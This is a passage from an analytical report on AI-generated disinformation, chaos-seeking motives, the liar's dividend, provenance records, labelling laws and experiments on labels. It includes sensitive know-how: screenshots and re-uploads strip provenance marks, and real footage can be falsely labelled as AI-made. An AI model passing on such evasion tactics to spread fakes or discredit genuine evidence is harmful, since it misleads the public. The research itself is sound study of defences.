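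Sam was willing to work for either side, as a chaos-seeker would be, so that willingness doesn't by itself show that someone wants disorder. Liberals also helped promote Emily Hart by leaving angry comments on her posts, so some people who spread the posts were trying to oppose them.

The owners of the many similar accounts are harder to identify. The Decoder's *AI-generated influencers flood social media with pro-Trump content ahead of midterms* describes a New York Times investigation that found at least 304 such accounts on TikTok alone. The Star's *Fervent and fake* (2026) describes an AI-generated female soldier whose Instagram account had nearly a million followers before its suspension. Some owners may be copying Sam's business and others may want to help Trump, but their posts would look much the same.

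Campaign advertisements are the clearest case of a political motive. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, found that many of the advertisements didn't disclose their use of AI. By 11 October the count had reached 220 advertisements and $137 million, according to Raw Story's *‘Want some crack?’* (2026). Walker (2026), in *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads*, reports that most came from Republican campaigns and showed Democratic opponents in invented scenes. The campaigns want to win, and a viewer who knows that a scene is invented may still remember it when voting.

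In these episodes, the makers whose aims are known wanted money or votes, and none of them said they wanted disorder. This may partly be because people with those aims are easier to find, since platforms can follow payments and campaigns have to report what they spend. Someone who makes a fake for the pleasure of watching people panic leaves no such records and has little reason to give an interview. Some people also share AI pictures with no obvious purpose. IZEW, an ethics centre at the University of Tübingen, describes online groups that do this playfully, and objects that research has concentrated on spammers and scammers.

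The people who make fakes and the people who share them can have different motives. The owner of Britain Today needed viewers to react to his videos, whether with fear, amusement or pleasure at seeing the government attacked. People who want to cause chaos could help someone like him by sharing his videos, even if they never made a fake themselves.

### Communities of nihilistic violence

Some online communities openly celebrate destruction. Researchers and police call violence nihilistic when people hurt others mainly out of hatred for humanity or society, with little or no political programme. The FBI uses the term "nihilistic violent extremists" for people who commit crimes out of such hatred and hope to make society collapse by spreading chaos.

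The best-known example is 764, a loose network that began around 2021. Its members befriend children online, then blackmail them into hurting themselves or producing sexual images, and gain status in the group by showing off the results. Other communities admire school shooters and encourage people to imitate them. Members of these communities may use Nazi or satanic symbols to shock people, without caring much about the beliefs behind them.

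This sounds much like an extreme version of the Need for Chaos, especially in how it combines status-seeking with destruction. But nobody seems to have given members of these communities the questionnaire, so the resemblance is only a reason to investigate. Even the lowest estimate of the High Chaos group, about a million American adults, is far larger than any of these networks is likely to be, so nearly all high scorers must have nothing to do with them.

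There is little public evidence about how much these communities use AI fakes. A blackmailer could use a faked sexual image just as they would a real one, so it would be surprising if none of these communities had tried it. That would be a serious crime against the person pictured, but it would not spread a political falsehood to the public.

The extremist uses of AI that Lala describes come from groups with a definite ideology. In 2023, the Islamic State group published a guide to using generative AI safely, and neo-Nazi networks have used cloned voices to produce English versions of Hitler's speeches, some of which drew more than 50 million views. Lala also suggests that the confusion deepfakes cause could push people towards extremism, because extremist groups offer simple and consistent explanations. This is plausible for ideological groups, although she doesn't show that it happened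 to anyone after Bondi. It fits nihilistic communities less well, since they have no such explanation.

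## How a threat model changes when the aim is disorder

A threat model describes who might cause harm, what they want, how they would go about it and what would stop them. Models of disinformation usually start with an organised actor with something to gain. Ricard, Yañez and Hora (2025), in *A Framework for Information Disorder*, built such a model from 95 studies, mostly in political science and public administration. The agents in their model usually hold institutional power and want an economic, social or political gain. They exploit a society's existing weaknesses, such as low trust in its institutions, and their falsehoods can make those weaknesses worse.

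Generative AI fits easily into this kind of model. Suppose a party wants pensioners in one district to think that its opponent will cut their pensions. It clones the opponent's voice to fake a recording of the opponent promising the cut, then advertises the recording to those pensioners. The plan succeeds if they believe the recording and vote accordingly.

The table compares this plan with an attempt to cause disorder. The right-hand column is an inference from how chaos-seekers answer questions about ordinary rumours.

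| | Aim is persuasion | Aim is disorder |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Government, party or company | Often one person acting alone |
| Content | A consistent and believable message | Anything damaging, even if it contradicts the last fake |
| Target | People whose beliefs or votes matter | Any side, or all of them |
| Success | Beliefs or votes change | People are angry, confused or busy responding |
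| Deterrent | Exposure of the lie or its source | Lack of attention, or personal consequences |

Someone who only wants to cause trouble can release one fake recording in which a politician promises to cut pensions and another in which the same politician promises to double them. A rival party that has warned of cuts can't release the second without contradicting itself. People who want disorder are therefore harder to detect, because investigators often find organised campaigns by looking for a repeated message.

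A repeated message doesn't reveal the motive, though. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) describes fakes in which Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced unpopular measures such as a tax on Christmas decorations or a ban on carrying hot drinks in public. The fakes were similar enough in structure to suggest an organised operation or people copying one another, but the data could not show which. People copying a successful format for money would leave the same pattern as a political campaign.

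The quality of a fake probably matters less when the aim is disorder, but this depends on the kind of disorder. A crude fake can make people angry at a politician or start an argument. Confusing people is harder. For example, a false evacuation order has to look genuine before anyone will leave home.

Exposure is a weaker deterrent when the aim is disorder. A political party caught faking a recording may lose votes, while an anonymous prankster loses little and may enjoy the attention. A public argument about whether a picture is real is a setback for someone who needs people to believe it, but it could be what someone seeking chaos wants.

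A threat model goes too far if it treats belief, disbelief and argument all as success, because then no outcome counts as failure and nobody can use the model to decide what to do. A chaos-seeker fails when hardly anybody sees the fake, or when people see it and carry on as before.

### Making fakes and checking them

Petersen and colleagues suggested that one way to cause disorder is to waste other people's time, and generative AI could make this easier. Suppose a fake takes five minutes to make and two hours to check. One person could then make 100 fakes in about 8 hours, but checking them all would take 200 hours, a full working week for five people.

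These times are only illustrative. In *When seeing is no longer believing*, Abu-Fadel (2026) reports that journalists say checking is getting harder, and lists AI manipulation, shrinking access to footage and rising costs among the reasons. But the ratio of 24 to 1 depends less on the exact times than on how many fakes anyone has to check.

| What happens to the 100 fakes | Hours to make | Hours to check |
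|---|---|---|
| All are different and all need checking | 8 | 200 |
| Only five spread far enough to need checking | 8 | 10 |
| All are versions of one fake, so one check covers them | 8 | 2 |
| Nobody sees them | 8 | 0 |

With these times, fact-checkers spend more time than the person making the fakes only if more than about one fake in 24 needs its own check. They can usually stay below that rate by ignoring fakes that few people have seen. A watermark or an obvious flaw can also shorten a check from hours to minutes.

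The ratio matters most for people who can't ignore a report. If someone sends a city a picture of a cracked bridge, an engineer may have to inspect the bridge even if only one person has seen the picture. Similarly, if fakes each show a different polling station closing early, election officials have to answer each one within hours, because a late answer is useless to voters who have already gone home.

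AI has changed the ratio of checking time to production time much less for text than for pictures. Typing a false claim always took about a minute, so a two-hour check already took about 120 times as long. Forging a convincing photograph used to take skill and perhaps several hours, about as long as checking one. With generative AI, people can make a false picture nearly as quickly as they can type a false sentence.

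### Fakes that harm people without convincing anyone

A fake can damage a politician even when viewers don't believe it. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. Some watched a deepfake of Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the Capitol rioters or of Sybrand Buma, a moderate Dutch politician, attacking immigrants. Viewers rated the deepfakes as much less believable than genuine speeches, but still thought less of both politicians afterwards.

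The damage was greatest among the politicians' own supporters. It had mostly faded by the end of the week, so one fake may do little lasting harm. However, seeing the Pelosi video twice made the damage worse. Michael Hameleers and his colleagues ran the experiment in 2021 with voice actors and slightly flawed video. Better fakes would presumably convince more people, but these results suggest that someone who wants to cause chaos doesn't need them.

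Fakes might also make people more distrustful in general. In *Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust*, Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian (2024) asked 2,735 Americans to rate the accuracy of news headlines, between 17 and 83 per cent of which were false. People who saw a higher proportion of false headlines trusted the news less afterwards. Few people's news is close to 83 per cent false, so the experiment is better evidence of what a flood of false news could do than of what people experience now.

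A test with newspaper readers found a much smaller loss of trust. In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) gave 17,199 readers of the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung a quiz that asked them either to pick out AI-generated pictures or to say where real pictures came from. Readers got only 28 per cent of the AI questions right, barely better than guessing among the four answers.

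The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations but lowered trust in news outlets and platforms by only 0.05. Readers who took it visited the newspaper's site 2.5 per cent more often over the next three days, and after five months slightly more of them still subscribed. They seem to have needed the newspaper more, even though they trusted it a little less, because they also trusted everything else less. Most already subscribed to a respected newspaper, so people who get their news from strangers on social media might react differently. A smaller survey of other people in February 2026 found no effect on concern.

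Distrust can also extend to the government. *False failures, real distrust* (Ahmed, Masood and colleagues, 2025) reports a June 2023 experiment in which some participants saw an AI-generated picture of a collapsed bridge in their own country. Americans who saw it scored 3.48 out of 5 on distrust of the government, compared with 3.19 for those who saw no picture. This difference only just reached statistical significance. In Singapore, the scores were 2.46 and 2.51, which is no real difference. The experiment had no group that saw a real collapse, so it doesn't show whether an AI picture does more harm than other bad news.

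Evidence from outside experiments is mixed. *Misinformation in action* compared survey answers with records of what people had read online, and found that those who had read misinformation trusted mainstream media less. But moderates and conservatives who had read it had more confidence in political institutions. Reading misinformation was therefore not consistently linked to distrust of the whole system, which a chaos-seeker might hope to create.

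Warnings about fakes can also make people distrustful. Altay and Acerbi (2023) cite research in which alarming accounts of deepfakes made people more sceptical of both real and fake videos. Participants in *Synthetic Realities* (2026), who knew that some clips might be AI-generated, correctly identified real ones only 64 per cent of the time. But some distrust is sensible. According to *How news coverage of misinformation shapes perceptions and trust*, people who saw coverage of misinformation trusted news on social media less and print news more.

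### The liar's dividend

If people know that convincing fakes exist, someone in a genuine recording can call it fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called the benefit of doing this the liar's dividend.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether politicians benefit from dismissing true stories as false, in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched a report of a real politician's embarrassing remark. Some then read an invented response in which the politician called the story false. One version of the response stressed how hard it is to know what is true nowadays, and the other blamed political opponents.

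When the scandal was reported in writing, stressing uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations compared with giving no response, and blaming opponents raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, the share of people who opposed the politician fell from about 44 per cent to between 32 and 34 per cent. Even people from the other party became a little more supportive.

Calling a video fake mostly failed to help politicians. Three of four tests with video showed no clear effect, and the fourth showed a gain of 0.14 standard deviations when the politician blamed opponents. That result came from late 2022, when more people had heard of deepfakes than in the first experiment in early 2021. Greater awareness might explain the gain, but so might the timing, just after an election, or the use of a different survey company. The false claims generally did not reduce trust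 in the media.

It is also unclear how the responses helped the politician. In the last experiment, 44 per cent of people who saw no response believed the politician had made the remark, compared with about 35 per cent of those who read a denial. Earlier experiments, whose questions about belief were less clear, found no reliable change. Some people may have known the politician was lying and welcomed an excuse to stay loyal.

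A later German experiment found a larger benefit for video, but with a different comparison. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people a genuine video of an American state politician slurring a speech, along with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. Those who read the false claim rated the politician's leadership about 1.2 points higher, on a scale from 1 to 7, than those who read the apology.

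Part of that gap probably comes from the apology, which admits that the politician was drunk at work. The false claim made people more likely to think the video was manipulated, but this accounted for only about 0.2 of the 1.2 points. The experiment had no group that read no response, so it can't show how much of the rest was a reward for lying and how much was a penalty for confessing. Trust in the media did not change here either.

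Real audiences can be harder to fool. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined reactions on Twitter after a Sudanese man claimed that a recording was AI-generated. Only 1.9 per cent accepted this. Many pointed to the inside jokes and local slang, which they thought AI could not produce, and one told him that he wasn't important enough for anyone to fake. The argument about jokes and slang will weaken as AI improves.

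A public figure can also cast doubt on recordings without identifying any. On 21 October 2026, four days after riots in France, President Emmanuel Macron accused foreign politicians of amplifying AI-generated images of the unrest. *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that he did not say which images he meant. Fake images may well have been circulating, so his omission isn't evidence that he was lying. But nobody could check such a general claim, and it could make people doubt genuine footage.

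Chaos-seekers who flood the internet with fakes could contribute to the liar's dividend, the benefit politicians get from dismissing real evidence as fake. They could also call real recordings fake themselves, which takes no software. It is unknown whether more fakes would increase the dividend, because the experiments on it varied what the politician said, not how many fakes people had seen.

### States and people who post for money

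Some governments also want disorder, but usually in another country and for a reason. In May 2016, two Facebook pages run from Russia promoted opposing demonstrations outside an Islamic centre in Houston. One page posed as a group of Texan patriots and the other as a Muslim organisation. A chaos-seeker might do the same, but a government presumably expects to gain from dividing a rival.

Governments and lone chaos-seekers may stop spreading misinformation for different reasons. A government can weigh the benefit of confusing a rival against the risk of sanctions or retaliation, and may stop if the risk is too great. It can also pay staff to keep going for years. A lone chaos-seeker has no foreign policy to protect and no budget, and may get bored.

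Governments, like individuals, may spread claims without caring whether anyone believes them. Schiff and colleagues note that authoritarian regimes have used misinformation to signal their power and to make people perform loyalty. A lie can serve these purposes even if everyone knows it is false.

People who post for money, like the man behind the Britain Today page, need reactions, not disorder, and would probably switch to harmless content if it earned more. Removing their income should therefore deter them, but it wouldn't affect someone who wants chaos and was never paid.

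People who want money, people who want chaos and foreign governments could all help one another without any contact. A man who wants money might post ten fakes to see which gets a reaction. Chaos-seekers share the nastiest one, so he earns money and learns what to make next. A foreign government's accounts could then spread the same fake without the government having to make one, which would also make its involvement harder to prove. Each step is plausible, and angry commenters did help to promote the AI-generated influencer Emily Hart. But nobody seems to have measured how much of a fake's spread comes from each group.

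If the groups do work like this, lone chaos-seekers mainly distribute fakes rather than make them. Counting how many chaos-seekers can use an image generator would then miss most of their effect, because other people already make more fakes than chaos-seekers could ever share.

### Would cheaper fakes change much?

The best reason to doubt that AI makes much difference is that falsehoods were already plentiful. Anyone could invent a rumour in a minute or put a false caption on an old photograph. People spend limited time on their phones, so doubling the number of fakes doesn't double the number they see. On this view, the spread of misinformation depends on how many people want it and what platforms show them, and AI changes neither very much.

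*Echoes of Doubt* reports that people encounter misinformation less often than is commonly assumed. Estimates from before the spread of generative AI put it at less than 1 per cent of the news people read or watched. In May 2024, OpenAI reported that it had disrupted five covert influence operations, and said they did not appear to have gained much of an audience from using its tools. These were organised groups with staff, so a single person with the same software would presumably struggle to do better.

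In the data Drolsbach and Pröllochs collected from X, 5 per cent of misleading posts were AI-made, and these got about 10 per cent more views than similar posts. As a rough estimate, if each one replaced an ordinary falsehood, AI increased total views of the misleading posts by only about half a per cent. The true figure would be higher if the researchers missed many AI-made posts or if some of the fakes added to ordinary falsehoods instead of replacing them.

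However, those data end in January 2025, and AI fakes have become more common and more convincing since then. Hany Farid, an expert on digital manipulation, estimates in CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026) that half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake. His estimate doesn't directly contradict the 1 per cent figure, which covers only news and is several years old. Farid's half could include fakes that don't misinform anyone about politics, such as a video of a cat playing the piano.

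The argument about attention applies to disorder as well as to persuasion, since a fake that nobody sees can't make anyone angry. But the argument has at least two gaps. First, real pictures are scarce in the first hours after an attack or a flood, when many people are looking for them, and AI can supply fake ones immediately. Second, the liar's dividend depends on people knowing that fakes are possible, and a few famous examples may be enough for that.

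Cheaper production probably matters less than the cost comparison suggests. It is likely to matter most during emergencies, in places with few fact-checkers, and for officials who have to investigate every report. It should matter least on an ordinary day, when a new fake of a president is one of thousands.

### How 54 experts rated the threat

The usual threat model also shapes what researchers ask experts. For *Experts disagree on how to fight AI disinformation*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) surveyed 54 specialists between July 2025 and March 2026. On a scale from 1 to 7, the specialists rated deepfake video the most threatening kind of AI content overall, at 6.19, followed by audio at 5.91, images at 5.74 and text at 5.57.

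The order varied by subject. Video scored highest in politics (6.31), text in health (5.80) and audio in finance (5.65), where criminals clone voices to commit fraud. Most of these differences are too small to be reliable with 54 people. When the experts chose up to three urgent risks, 78 per cent included election interference by deepfake video.

The sample was skewed. Only about 12 per cent of the people the researchers contacted took part, nearly all participants were from Europe or North America, and those most worried about AI disinformation may have been the most eager to respond. The ratings measure what experts fear, not how much harm each kind of content has done.

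None of the rated questions covered who spreads AI disinformation or why. Some of the listed risks imply a motive, such as money for voice-cloning fraud, but the experts could not indicate in their ratings whether they worried more about a foreign government, a paid content farm or someone who enjoys watching people panic. Their answers might have changed the ranking. Video may belong first if the danger is that people will believe a fake, but cheap images and text could be just as useful to someone who only wants to start an argument.

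Loth and colleagues group the possible remedies by whether they act on the content, its audience, its producer or its distribution. Someone who shares another person's fake out of malice doesn't fit neatly into this scheme, because they begin as part of the audience and become part of the distribution.

Some experts do worry about more than persuasion. *The Verification Crisis* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reports that, in an earlier part of the survey, a policy adviser feared that people would "stop believing in the possibility of truth altogether". This harm can occur even if nobody believes the misinformation, but the remark doesn't show whether anyone is trying to cause it.

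Ricard and colleagues consider motive mostly for powerful actors. They leave individual psychology out of their framework, partly because they found few studies of it in their fields and partly because they think social conditions explain more. This is a reasonable choice for a model of how whole societies become vulnerable. Chaos-seekers are few, and nobody can reliably identify them from a post. A platform can limit how far unverified videos travel during a riot without knowing why anyone shared them. Motive matters much more for remedies that work only on people who don't want to share fakes.

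## Whether AI labels and provenance records can reduce sharing

A label can stop someone from sharing a fake only if the post carries the label and the person notices and believes it. The label must then change what they think of the content, and that change must make them less willing to share it.

A chaos-seeker who doesn't care about truth could believe a label saying that AI made a picture of Trump kissing an aide and still repost it, though this is an inference from surveys about ordinary rumours. Other people often don't see a label at all, because most fakes on sensitive subjects don't have one.

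### How a provenance record works

The main industry standard for provenance records is Content Credentials. A camera or AI image generator that follows it creates a record along with the file. According to a Washington Post article in the AI Incident Database, the record can include the camera model, the editing software or the AI system that generated the content.

The software also calculates a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. It then signs the record and the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If somebody edits the picture without adding a new signed entry, the hash no longer matches. This makes a record hard to forge, but anyone can remove it by taking a screenshot, because the record is usually stored as metadata, extra data in the file that a screenshot doesn't copy. When somebody uploads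 a file with its record intact, a platform can read the record and display a label.

A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the picture itself. Google's version, SynthID, can still fail after heavy compression or editing. The EBU, an association of public broadcasters, found that SynthID missed a photo of a screen showing an AI-generated picture.

A missing record proves little, because the picture could come from an older camera, an AI tool that adds no record or a platform that removed it. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, uploaded AI-generated files to four platforms and downloaded them. Most of the original signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own tools could detect. Someone who saves a fake from one platform and posts it on another may therefore remove the evidence without meaning to.

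Even a complete provenance record does little to establish whether a post is true, because it describes the file and not the caption. Someone who wants to cause panic can post a genuine photograph of an old flood, with its camera record intact, and write that the water is rising now.

### What the law requires

In the European Union, the labelling rules in the AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. Companies that provide generative AI must add machine-readable marks to its output, and people who use it to make deepfakes must disclose this visibly. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that a law passed in July postponed the Act's rules on high-risk AI to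 December 2027, but left the substance of these duties unchanged. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of global annual revenue, as Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan note in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*

The Act exempts individuals who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. Rijsbosch and colleagues think this exemption could cover a large share of social media users. Someone who makes a fake because they enjoy watching people argue may therefore have no duty to label it, although the company that provides the software must still mark the file.

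A separate law, the Digital Services Act, covers platforms. Those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce risks, including those to elections and public security. The law lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one way to reduce these risks but doesn't strictly require them.

The first phase of California's AI transparency law took effect at almost the same time as the European rules. Maxwell (2026) writes in *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images* that the law requires embedded data that people can use to verify AI-generated images and audio. AI companies must now also offer the public a way to detect their own output. In August, Indicator, a publication about digital deception, found that seven providers seemed to have no such tool. Only one company's tool recognised every test image from its own AI.

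China's rules go further. Since September 2025, they have required both visible labels and metadata on AI-generated text, audio, images and video, and people can face penalties for removing a label or for labelling human-made content as AI. By March 2026, India, South Korea and Vietnam had also approved labelling rules or were about to bring them into force, according to Indicator. In the US, President Biden's 2023 order on AI promoted watermarking standards, but the Trump administration repealed it in 2025.

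### How many fakes carry a label

Rijsbosch and colleagues tested platforms on 21 September 2026 with 17 realistic pictures and videos from ten AI tools. Freely available tools could detect signals in 15 of the files. The table shows how many uploads had an automatic label after 24 hours.

| Platform | Uploads labelled | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | 82% |
| YouTube (videos only) | 5 of 8 | 63% |
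| TikTok | 10 of 17 | 59% |
| X | 7 of 17 | 41% |

Instagram had done much worse in March, when it labelled 15 of the 105 AI images that Indicator posted. The two audits used different tools, so platform improvements may not explain the whole difference. Labelling can also get worse. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, noted that YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models in the March audit but missed the one OpenAI video it received in September.

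These tests were easy because nobody had tried to hide anything. Rijsbosch and colleagues also examined 500 real posts by hand. They had found 400 of these by searching for subjects such as war, floods and Trump, and they identified 43 deepfakes among those 400. The platform or the creator had labelled 14 of the 43 (33 per cent), though with so few posts the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 50 per cent. The researchers counted only posts with clear visual signs of generation or manipulation, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes.

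Labels were much more common on posts that the researchers found with search terms such as "deepfake" and "madewithai". Labels are least needed on these posts because the people who share them already advertise their use of AI. Those people are probably also more willing to label it and less likely to remove the marks.

On 2 December 2026, Meta announced a stricter policy for Facebook and Instagram. *Facebook expands AI disclosures* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Facebook will stop recommending realistic AI content that it detects if the creator hasn't labelled it. Creators can restore their reach by adding a label, but those who repeatedly fail to label such content face restrictions on their whole page. *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) questions whether Meta will enforce the policy effectively. The policy also depends on Meta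 detecting AI content, which is harder once someone has removed the marks that identify it.

### Noticing a label and believing it

Even when a post has a label, people may not see it. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that 40 per cent of Instagram's labels and 18 per cent of YouTube's appeared only in the post's description, which takes a click or two to open. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* counts a view whenever the label loads, so its figures don't show how many people read the label.

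*Human or AI?* (Lockhart and Tessono, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,472 Canadians in late 2024. Small labels on a mock Facebook feed had no meaningful effect on trust or sharing. A label that covered the whole post until the user removed it reduced how many people saw the content, but no platform used such a label at the time.

A fake can still influence people who notice its label and believe it. Clark and Lewandowsky, in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, showed people deepfakes of someone confessing to a crime or moral offence. Many participants relied on the confession when judging guilt, including some who accepted the warning that it was fake. This resembles the earlier finding that deepfakes damaged the reputations of the politicians they depicted, even among viewers who doubted the videos.

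### What labels do to belief and sharing

The most informative evidence on sharing comes from *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025), which reports two experiments with 7,579 Americans in October and December 2023. Each participant saw one social media post with a misleading AI-generated picture, either unlabeled or with one of several labels. The labels described how the picture was made, its potential to mislead, or both. Participants rated how likely they were to share the post and, after an unrelated task, how much they believed its claims.

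Taken together, the labels reduced belief by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. They reduced willingness to share by less, 0.15 and 0.11.

The plain "AI-generated" label, which is closest to what platforms use, had even less effect on sharing. In the first experiment it lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations but willingness to share by only 0.04. In the second it lowered willingness to share by 0.07. Neither effect on sharing was statistically distinguishable from zero, but the results are also consistent with a reduction of about 0.15.

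Labels that warned people about the content did somewhat better. In October, a "Manipulated" label reduced belief by 0.27, and all three labels that didn't mention AI reduced willingness to share. In December, a label combining "AI-generated" with a warning that the picture could mislead people reduced belief by 0.34, more than any other label in that experiment. But the effects on sharing were smaller than in October, and many were no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The evidence that stronger wording reduces sharing is weaker than the evidence that it reduces belief.

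Careless participants would probably make labels look less effective than they are, because someone who clicks without reading can't react to a label. Wittenberg and colleagues recruited people through Lucid, which has known problems with inattentive participants, and used two simple attention checks to remove the worst cases. On the other hand, each person saw only one post, and some still said they had missed the label at first. More people would miss it in a busy feed.

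Later studies mostly found the same gap between belief and sharing. *Labeling Synthetic Content* (2025) tested ten label designs on 911 people. The labels made people more likely to think content was AI-made, but didn't significantly change how willing they were to like, comment on or share it. The effect on belief may weaken as AI becomes familiar. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a British survey experiment about written content, found that labels lowered perceived accuracy less when researchers had first drawn people's attention to the use of AI in writing.

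### Labels and people who want chaos

Chaos-seekers may plausibly ignore labels, but no published label experiment appears to have tested this directly by grouping people according to their Need for Chaos or dark traits such as psychopathy. Wittenberg and colleagues compared groups by characteristics such as age and digital literacy and found small differences that were inconsistent between their two experiments.

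Labels must have a weak effect on sharing mostly because ordinary people don't change their minds about sharing when they see one. It is unlikely that labels work on most people and that chaos-seekers offset the effect by sharing labelled fakes more. If a label reduced willingness to share by 0.1 standard deviations among 95 per cent of people, the other 5 per cent would have to become 1.9 standard deviations more willing to cancel it out, which would be a very large reaction to a small banner.

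Labels might still have a smaller attraction for chaos-seekers, who could use them to find posts likely to start an argument. Someone accused of spreading a lie could also point out that the post was labelled. Facebook's new policy adds a practical advantage, because a labelled fake can still appear in recommendations while an unlabelled one may not. An experiment could test whether labels attract chaos-seekers by giving people the Need for Chaos questionnaire, then showing everyone the same fakes, with labels for a random half of the participants.

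### When a label can stop a fake from spreading

Even if chaos-seekers ignore a label, it could stop a fake from spreading by discouraging people who see their posts from sharing them. In a simple model, the number of new shares that each share produces is the number of people who see it multiplied by their average chance of sharing it. The post keeps spreading while this number is above 1, so a label would have to bring it below 1 for the post to die out.

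Suppose that 40 people see each share and 5 per cent of them are chaos-seekers. Chaos-seekers have a 20 per cent chance of sharing the post, and everyone else has a 2 per cent chance. The average chance is 0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.029, so each share leads on average to 40 × 0.029 = 1.16 new ones. If chaos-seekers behaved like everyone else, the figure would be 0.80 and the post would die out even without a label.

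If a label has no effect on chaos-seekers but reduces everyone else's chance of sharing by 40 per cent, from 2 per cent to 1.2 per cent, the average number of new shares each share produces falls to 0.86. Starting from 100 shares, the tenth round would bring about 21 new shares with the label, compared with about 440 without it. The table shows results under other assumptions.

| Situation | New shares per share |
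|---|---|
| 5% chaos-seekers, no label | 1.16 |
| 5% chaos-seekers, label | 0.86 |
| 5% chaos-seekers, label on only a third of copies | 1.06 |
| 5% chaos-seekers, label raises their chance of sharing to 30% | 1.06 |
| 50% chaos-seekers, no label | 4.40 |
| 50% chaos-seekers, label | 4.24 |

When half the viewers are chaos-seekers, the label makes almost no difference because they account for 4.00 of the 4.40 new shares. An online group devoted to provocation might have a similar mix of viewers. The label could still reduce sharing once the post leaves the group and reaches ordinary users.

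The model's numbers are invented, and the 40 per cent reduction is a high estimate. In the main example, the label would need to reduce other people's sharing by more than about 21 per cent to stop the spread, and the experiments on the plain "AI-generated" label don't suggest that it does this reliably. The tenfold difference between chaos-seekers and other people is a guess, since nobody has measured how often high scorers share fakes online. The model also assumes that every round reaches new people with the same mix of chaos-seekers, but chaos-seekers probably have more chaos-seeking followers than other people do, which would make labels less effective.

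### Costs for genuine news

Labels can also make people doubt or ignore genuine news. Miotto, Priante and Li (2025), in *Seeing Isn’t Believing*, found that people generally considered news from reliable sources more credible and shared it more. This advantage shrank when plausible deepfakes were present, especially labelled ones. The labels did not change engagement with the deepfakes. If that pattern holds on real platforms, labelling a fake could help someone trying to cause chaos, because the fake would spread as before while reliable news spread less.

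Labelling some posts may also lead people to assume that the rest are real. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested this with 877 German Instagram users, who saw six AI-generated pictures and six genuine photographs. In the groups that saw labels, only three of the six AI pictures had one. The labels made those pictures seem less authentic by about 0.27 standard deviations. They also made unlabelled pictures seem more authentic, but this effect was about a fifth as large.

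Unlabelled pictures seem only slightly more authentic as a result, but there may be many more of them than labelled ones. If both effects stayed the same size and applied to all fakes, labelling fewer than about one fake in six would make fakes seem more authentic on average. At the 33 per cent that Rijsbosch and colleagues found, labels would still make fakes seem slightly less authentic on average. The effect on unlabelled pictures might be smaller when labels are rarer, since people would have less reason to expect one.

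Labelling may also put honest creators at a disadvantage. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies in which labelled posts received less engagement, which gives people who want attention or money a reason to hide their use of AI. Meta's new policy could offset this by reducing the reach of unlabelled posts too.

Someone who wants to cause chaos could also put a false label on genuine content. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) describes earlier research in which maliciously applied misinformation labels made authentic content less credible. If a platform lets users label their own posts, someone could upload real footage of a violent arrest and mark it as AI-generated. This takes no technical skill and would help anyone who wanted to dismiss the footage as fake.

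## Whether fact-checks and accuracy reminders can reduce sharing

Fact-checks give people knowledge they lack, while accuracy reminders are meant for people who prefer to share true things but are too distracted to check. Neither seems suited to someone who knows a story is false and wants to share it anyway to cause chaos.

Nearly all the research on these remedies concerns ordinary news stories, so applying it to AI-generated pictures is an inference.

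### What a reminder does in theory

Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*, describe the decision to share as a sum of considerations. With only two considerations, accuracy and amusement, the value of sharing a post is:

value = −(a₁ × b₁ × how false it is) + (a₂ × b₂ × how funny it is)

Each *b* is how much the person cares about that consideration, and each *a* is 1 if the person is thinking about it and 0 if not. People can think about only a few things at once, and a feed full of jokes, family photos and like counts tends to draw their attention away from accuracy. A reminder makes it more likely that *a*₁ is 1, but it doesn't change how much anyone cares.

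Suppose a false post is worth 3 to someone as a joke, but their dislike of spreading falsehoods subtracts 4. They share the post if they think only about the joke, but if a reminder makes them consider accuracy too, the value falls to −1 and they don't. A reminder makes no difference to someone who doesn't care about accuracy (b₁ = 0), and it would make the post more attractive to someone who enjoys spreading falsehoods (b₁ < 0).

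The theory does leave one way for a reminder to affect someone indifferent to truth. Because attention is limited, thinking about accuracy might push the joke out of mind, and with it the person's reason for sharing, though this would be a side effect. Pennycook and Rand mention trolling and the Need for Chaos as a rival explanation for why people share falsehoods, and they expect reminders to have no meaningful effect on people who do so knowingly.

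### The 2021 experiments

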